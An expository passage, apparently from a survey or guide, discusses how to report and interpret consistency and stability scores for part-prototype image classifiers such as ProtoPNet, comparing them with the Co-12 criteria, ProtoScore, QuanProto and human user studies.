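A paper that publishes consistency or stability scores should include enough detail for someone else to reproduce and compare them:

- **Settings.** Give the backbone and its pretraining data, the cropping, the size of the input and feature map, the box size, the consistency threshold, and the noise in colour levels. State how the calculation treats hidden parts and left-right pairs.
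- **Prototypes.** Give the number before and after pruning, and score both sets if possible. For shared prototypes, state which images each one was tested on.
- **Extra information.** List any part masks, keypoints or other networks that helped in training.
- **Baselines from other papers.** Mark each number as copied or rerun. Take the accuracy and both scores from the same trained network.
- **Seeds.** Train several times and give the mean and spread of the scores. *OPAL* does this for accuracy, with three seeds, but gives no spread for consistency or stability.
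- **Intervals.** Draw 200 species at random with replacement, recompute the score, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For a consistency score of 70 with 2,000 prototypes, the margin would be about 2 points if all prototypes were independent, but about 6 if the ten prototypes of a species always passed or failed together. To compare two networks, use the same drawn species for both and compute the interval of the difference.
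- **Distribution.** Plot each prototype's largest part fraction and its share of stable images. Add a measure of duplicates. *OPAL* counts how many different positions a species' prototypes peak at: five prototypes with two peak positions get a collapse score of 1 − (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. On CUB, removing the competition between prototypes raised the average from 1.7% to 77.3%.
- **Trivial baselines.** Score a constant box for each species and the prototype's own boxes after exchanging them between images. Report separately how many prototypes pass only because of a part that is visible in a few photographs.

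## Judge what the scores say about explanation quality

A network can have high consistency and stability scores and still explain its decisions badly, because these scores measure only a small part of what people need from an explanation. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, divide explanation quality into twelve properties and suggest tests of each for part-prototype networks:

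| Property | Question | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the explanation match what the model does? | Delete the highlighted pixels |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | Ask people to predict the model's output |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | Retrain with another seed and compare |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Alter the image slightly |
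| Contrastivity | Does the explanation differ for other outcomes? | Check that different prototypes peak in different places |
| Covariate complexity | How hard are its features to understand? | Compare a prototype's patches with part labels |
| Compactness | How large is it? | Count the prototypes |
| Composition | How is it organised and presented? | Show the same content in different formats |
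| Confidence | Does it include reliable probabilities? | Compare the probabilities with the results |
| Context | Does it suit the user's needs? | Run a study with real users |
| Coherence | Does it agree with what people already know? | Compare it with labels or ask for ratings |
| Controllability | Can the user change it? | Let people disable prototypes |

The stability score tests continuity. Nauta and Seifert say that the explanation should stay the same if the model still makes the same classification, but the score's formula does not take the classification into account. Suppose noise changes the predicted species in 5 of 29 images, and the box moves to other parts in 4 of those 5 and in 2 of the other 24. The prototype's stability is then 23/29, or 0.79, over all images, but 22/24, or 0.92, over the images where the predicted species stays the same.

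Schlinge and colleagues place the consistency score under covariate complexity in QuanProto, because a prototype that always marks the same part is easier to understand. The score does not test the property called consistency, but it does test coherence to some extent, since CUB's labels reflect how people divide up a bird.

### Different meanings of consistency

ProtoPNet always gives the same map for the same photograph, so the harder requirement in the Co-12 scheme is that retraining should not change the explanation. If one training run gives a species ten head prototypes and another gives it ten wing prototypes, both networks could have a consistency score of 100 even though they explain the same photograph differently.

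| Source | Consistency | Response to small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Share of prototypes that cover one part in at least 80% of images | Stability: share of images where the covered parts stay the same |
| Nauta and Seifert | Identical inputs get identical explanations, also after retraining | Continuity: similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Schlinge and colleagues | Average coverage over the labelled parts | Continuity: changes in the peak, the map and the ranking |
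| *From Confusion to Clarity* | Closeness of the prototypes of retrained models | Continuity: closeness of the nearest prototypes before and after noise |

*From Confusion to Clarity* presents ProtoScore, a benchmark mainly for time series, whose prototypes stand for whole samples instead of parts. To measure consistency, it retrains the model several times and uses each new model's decoder to turn its prototypes back into input data. It then encodes them with the original model and calculates their average distance $\bar d$ from the original prototypes. The score is

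$$\text{CS}=\exp(-\bar d)$$

The continuity score applies the same formula to the average shift in each sample's closest prototype when noise is added. The noise has a standard deviation of 5% of the average range of the data.

The two scores can differ widely. On ECG200, a dataset of heart recordings, five models trained with a method called MAP had continuity scores between 0.97 and 1.00 but consistency scores between 0.28 and 0.46. Noise hardly changed which prototype was closest, but retraining produced noticeably different prototypes. The absolute values are harder to interpret because they depend on the scale of the feature space. A score of 0.46 corresponds to an average distance of 0.78. Doubling all distances would lower the score to 0.21, even though the arrangement of prototypes would be the same.

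ProtoPNet has no decoder, so ProtoScore's consistency measure would need adapting. One could take the source photographs of a retrained network's prototypes, run them through the original network, and compare the feature vectors at the source positions with the original prototypes.

QuanProto keeps the part labels but changes the calculation. Schlinge and colleagues record how often a prototype's box covers each part across the test set, which gives a list $l$ of part percentages. They then take the average of the list instead of its largest value, and use no threshold:

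$$\text{Consistency}=\frac{1}{|l|}\sum_{j=1}^{|l|}l_j$$

The formula does not specify whether $l$ includes parts that the box never covers. If all 15 parts count, a prototype whose box contains the throat and no other part in all 29 images scores 1/15, or 0.07. If only covered parts count, it scores 1.00, but this drops to 0.52 if the box also contains the beak in a single image. The prototype would count as consistent in every case under Huang and colleagues' method. With all 15 parts included, the average also favours large boxes, and a box around the whole bird would score highest.

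Schlinge and colleagues found low consistency in ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, and concluded that prototypes tend to capture several parts. The scores are weak evidence for this, because averaging over all parts would give a low result even for a prototype that always marks the same part. Their pictures support the conclusion better. The researchers could often guess a prototype's concept from one test image, but the nearest training image frequently showed something else.

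Their continuity results are also relevant to the stability score, which depends only on where activation peaks. In ProtoPool, the peak's position changed much more than the broader activation pattern did.

### What a consistent location leaves open

A box that falls on the feet in every photograph does not tell the user whether the prototype responds to their colour, their shape or something else. Nauta and colleagues developed their 2020 analysis to answer this question. They trained a ProtoPNet on CUB and made five altered versions of each photograph:

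- **Contrast:** they averaged the photograph with its mean grey value.
- **Saturation:** they averaged it with its greyscale version.
- **Hue:** they shifted the colours, which can turn a blue bird purple.
- **Shape:** they displaced the pixels along horizontal and vertical sine waves.
- **Texture:** they applied a denoising filter, which blurs fine patterns but preserves the outline.

They adjusted the strengths so that every alteration moved the training images' feature vectors by the same average distance. For prototype $j$ and image $k$, the importance of property $i$ is the drop in similarity, $g_{j,k}-\hat g_{i,j,k}$, where $\hat g$ is the similarity after the alteration. They measured both similarities at the same position, so a shift in the location of the peak could not affect the result.

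A prototype's overall importance scores are weighted averages over the training images:

$$\phi_{i,j}=\frac{\sum_k (g_{j,k}-\hat g_{i,j,k})\,g_{j,k}}{\sum_k g_{j,k}}$$

The weights reduce the influence of photographs in which the prototype has no good match. In this invented example, a prototype marks the feet, which are hidden in the third photograph:

| Photograph | Original similarity | After hue change | After shape change |
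|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For hue, the importance is (2.0 × 5.0 + 1.5 × 4.0 + 0)/9.5 = 1.68. For shape, it is (0.3 × 5.0 + 0.2 × 4.0 + 0)/9.5 = 0.24, so the prototype mainly responds to the colour of the feet. An unweighted average would give hue only 1.17, because the hidden feet would count as evidence that colour does not matter. Another prototype could have the weighted hue and shape values reversed and still get the same consistency score.

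Nauta and colleagues found a real prototype of this kind. Its source patch shows webbed feet, but hue was its most important property, and its closest matches from other species had red feet. A person looking at the patch might expect it to match other web-footed birds. Another prototype's source patch shows a red eye, but hue mattered little, and the prototype also matched black-eyed birds with dark and light stripes around the eye.

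The reason for a match can also change from image to image. One prototype responded mostly to shape overall, but some test images matched it mainly because of hue, texture or contrast. This could happen even with a consistency score of 100 and a box that always fell on the same part.

Denoising can slightly change shapes as well as texture, so the method does not fully separate the five properties. Because the alterations have equal average effects on the feature vectors, the results are better for comparing prototypes than for deciding whether the network as a whole relies more on colour or shape. Nauta and colleagues also report that the importance scores from training and test images do not differ significantly, but the tiny p-values they give would normally indicate a significant difference. The matches with red-footed and black-eyed birds are more convincing.

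### How people judge prototypes

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people notice a classifier's mistakes. Its experiments had nearly 1,000 participants and covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two heat-map methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet. Participants did not see species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. For ProtoPNet, they also rated how similar each prototype looked to the matched region. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one.

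In Kim and colleagues' study of several explanation methods, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they had to choose between four predictions, they were right only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These are the study's headline figures, not results for ProtoPNet alone. For the prototype networks, the study also found that people's similarity judgments differed from the models'.

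In a related test, participants tried to predict the model's output from its explanations. According to Nauta and Seifert, participants succeeded in 43% (ProtoTree) to 48% (Grad-CAM) of cases where the model was right, and in 33% to 36% of cases where it was wrong. For ProtoTree, participants only had to follow the tree's last two decisions, which lead to four possible classes, so even a much simplified explanation was hard to use.

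Better consistency would not necessarily help users notice mistakes. If a network confuses two woodpecker species, a consistent head prototype will match one woodpecker's head with another's, which looks reasonable. A prototype that matched a head with a foot would be a worse explanation, but it might make users more suspicious of the wrong answer.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* criticises HIVE for testing only two part-prototype networks on one dataset and using fine-grained ratings that people may interpret differently. It also objects that the study hid the similarity scores and showed rectangles that can cover more than the activated area. In the paper's own first experiment, participants chose the more interpretable of two prototypes from different methods. The methods were six part-prototype networks and ACE, an unsupervised method for finding visual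 concepts. The pictures outlined the area with activation above 70% instead of showing a rectangle.

Such a choice is easier to interpret than a rating on a scale, but it is about how a single picture looks. A participant could prefer a clear picture of a head even if the prototype usually marks the wing in new photographs.

### People and part labels can disagree

A search found no study that correlates human ratings with the consistency or stability score, though one may exist. The closest evidence is about other measures. Nauta and Seifert report that automated comparisons with labels have correlated poorly with people's behaviour in several user studies. In HIVE, for example, there was almost no correlation between how well heat maps located the object and how confident participants were when they predicted the model's output.

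They also describe a study in which 15 people judged how useful prototypes were for identifying a class. The participants found 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's totally useful. ProtoPNet is also more consistent than ProtoTree in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, but with only two networks, the two rankings had an even chance of matching by luck.

The user study in *Personalized Interpretability* asked about inconsistency directly. It tested YoursProtoP, the system that splits mixed prototypes, with 54 participants, 18 for each of three datasets. For each dataset, they judged ten PIP-Net prototypes, labelled the patches of those they found inconsistent, and then judged the results of the split:

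| Dataset | Judged inconsistent | Judged more consistent after the split | Agreement between participants on patch labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

The first column shows that people usually agreed with the researchers' selection of the ten prototypes whose patches formed the most dissimilar groups. Because of that selection, it does not show how common inconsistent prototypes are. Without randomly selected prototypes for comparison, we cannot know how often participants would have called any prototype inconsistent when asked. The judgments after the split have a similar weakness, since participants knew that the system had tried to improve the prototypes.

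The bird prototypes had an average purity of 0.84 before the split, so about eight in ten of a prototype's patches contained the same labelled part. People still called almost all of these prototypes inconsistent. One likely reason is that patches can share a keypoint but look different. The paper shows a prototype that combines throat and head regions of different colours, and a small patch around the throat may well include the keypoint of a neighbouring head part. Purity rose only to 0.90 after the split, even though participants found most of the new prototypes clearly better.

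This compares two averages, so it does not show how purity and human judgment are related across prototypes. It also does not involve the consistency score. But that score uses the same keypoints and a larger box, so it could miss the same differences in appearance.

### Arguments for and against automatic scores

Huang and colleagues argue that using part annotations "guarantees objective and reproducible evaluation results". Anyone with the same network, labels and settings will get the same consistency score, and nobody can improve it by choosing attractive pictures. The score also takes so little computation that it can be calculated after every training epoch.

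Human judgments cost more, but a research group could still afford them for a final comparison. In *Personalized Interpretability*, participants in the bird study made about 120 decisions in just over six minutes, or about one every three seconds. At that speed, judging each of ProtoPNet's roughly 58,000 pairs of prototypes and test images once would take about 49 hours and cost around £630 at the study's pay rate of £12.84 an hour. Repeating this for each of 100 training epochs would be too expensive, and measuring disagreement between people would require several judgments per pair.

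Critics can answer that a repeatable calculation may still measure the wrong thing. Nauta and Seifert point out that a meaningful prototype may represent a colour, texture or shape that matches no labelled part. For example, a prototype for bright blue, like the one in PIP-Net, might respond to a species with a blue crown, back and wings. The box might contain the crown in 40% of photographs, the back in 35% and a wing in 25%. The prototype would then fail the consistency test, even though a person who saw several of its patches would easily see that it represents bright blue.

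A defender of the score can reply that ProtoPNet's user sees only one source patch. The user might see a patch of a blue crown beside a box on a blue wing, with no mention of colour, so failing this prototype is a useful warning. The analysis by Nauta and colleagues could confirm that hue drives the match, and the explanation could then include that information.

Once it does, the consistency score tests a claim that is no longer part of the explanation. A better test would check how often the box falls on something blue. CUB has colour labels for many parts, so researchers could calculate this without new annotations. The score could still require hits in 80% of images, but count a hit whenever the box contains any part labelled blue.

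Another objection is that the network doesn't have to divide a bird into the 15 parts that CUB's designers chose. It might respond to the edge between the nape and the back, or to the stripes around an eye. The score partly measures agreement with the annotators' choices, so training with part masks can raise it.

A good argument for involving human concepts is that explanations are for people, and people talk about beaks and wings. If nobody can recognise what a prototype responds to, it fails as an explanation even if the network uses it reliably. But this does not show that those 15 parts are the right concepts to use, since people also recognise stripes and colours.

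Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Participants in the pets study agreed on only half of the patch labels. Nauta and Seifert also cite an experiment on text and tables in which people's ratings of explanations did not predict how well they could use those explanations to anticipate the model's behavior. Asking people to perform a task may therefore be more informative than asking for their opinion.

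One such task is intruder detection. Participants see several patches that strongly match a prototype and one that does not, and have to find the odd one out. The task needs no part labels, and a prototype that represents the color blue could pass as easily as one that represents a head. Nauta and Seifert describe an earlier study of visual concepts in which 97% to 99% of answers were correct, which suggests that the task was too easy. They propose making it harder by including weaker matches, or an intruder that is slightly similar to the prototype.

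*From Confusion to Clarity* recommends using automatic scores to choose which explanations to test in user studies, which reduces the cost of the studies but does not replace them. For part-prototype networks, researchers should include some prototypes with low consistency scores. If they removed all of these beforehand, participants would never see the blue prototype, and the researchers could not learn from the study that it was useful despite its low score.
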